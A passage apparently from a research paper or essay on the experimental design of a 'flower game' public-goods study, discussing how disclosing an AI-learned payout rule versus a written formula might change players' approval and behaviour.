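In the flower game, players preferred the explained formula to the planner, but the two groups differed in both the rule and the explanation they were given. A cleaner experiment would have four groups, two playing under the planner and two under the formula, and only one group in each pair would read how payouts work. Comparing the two groups under the same rule would isolate the effect of the explanation.

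Disclosure might lower approval too. A tail player who is happy with her payouts may be less happy to learn that the formula counted her coin five times as heavily because her vote was easier to win. Lockwood and Weinzierl's survey suggests that opinions about taxing the rich can shift with the facts people are given. If approval falls after people learn something true and relevant, the earlier votes were weaker support for the rule than they seemed.

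People would also play differently if they knew the rule. A head who knows about the threshold has no reason to give 4 coins, since a fifth could bring back far more than it costs. Some heads would give more and others might give up, and either response would change the fund, everyone's payouts and the vote. Asking players of the old game whether they approve of the written rule would miss these changes, so a fair test has to show people the rule and let them play again.

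The best rule may depend on whether players are told what it is. Tacchetti and colleagues suggested that the network overpaid generous players partly because this helped people discover that giving was profitable. Players who have read the rule don't need to discover this, so a network trained on informed players might learn to be less harsh.
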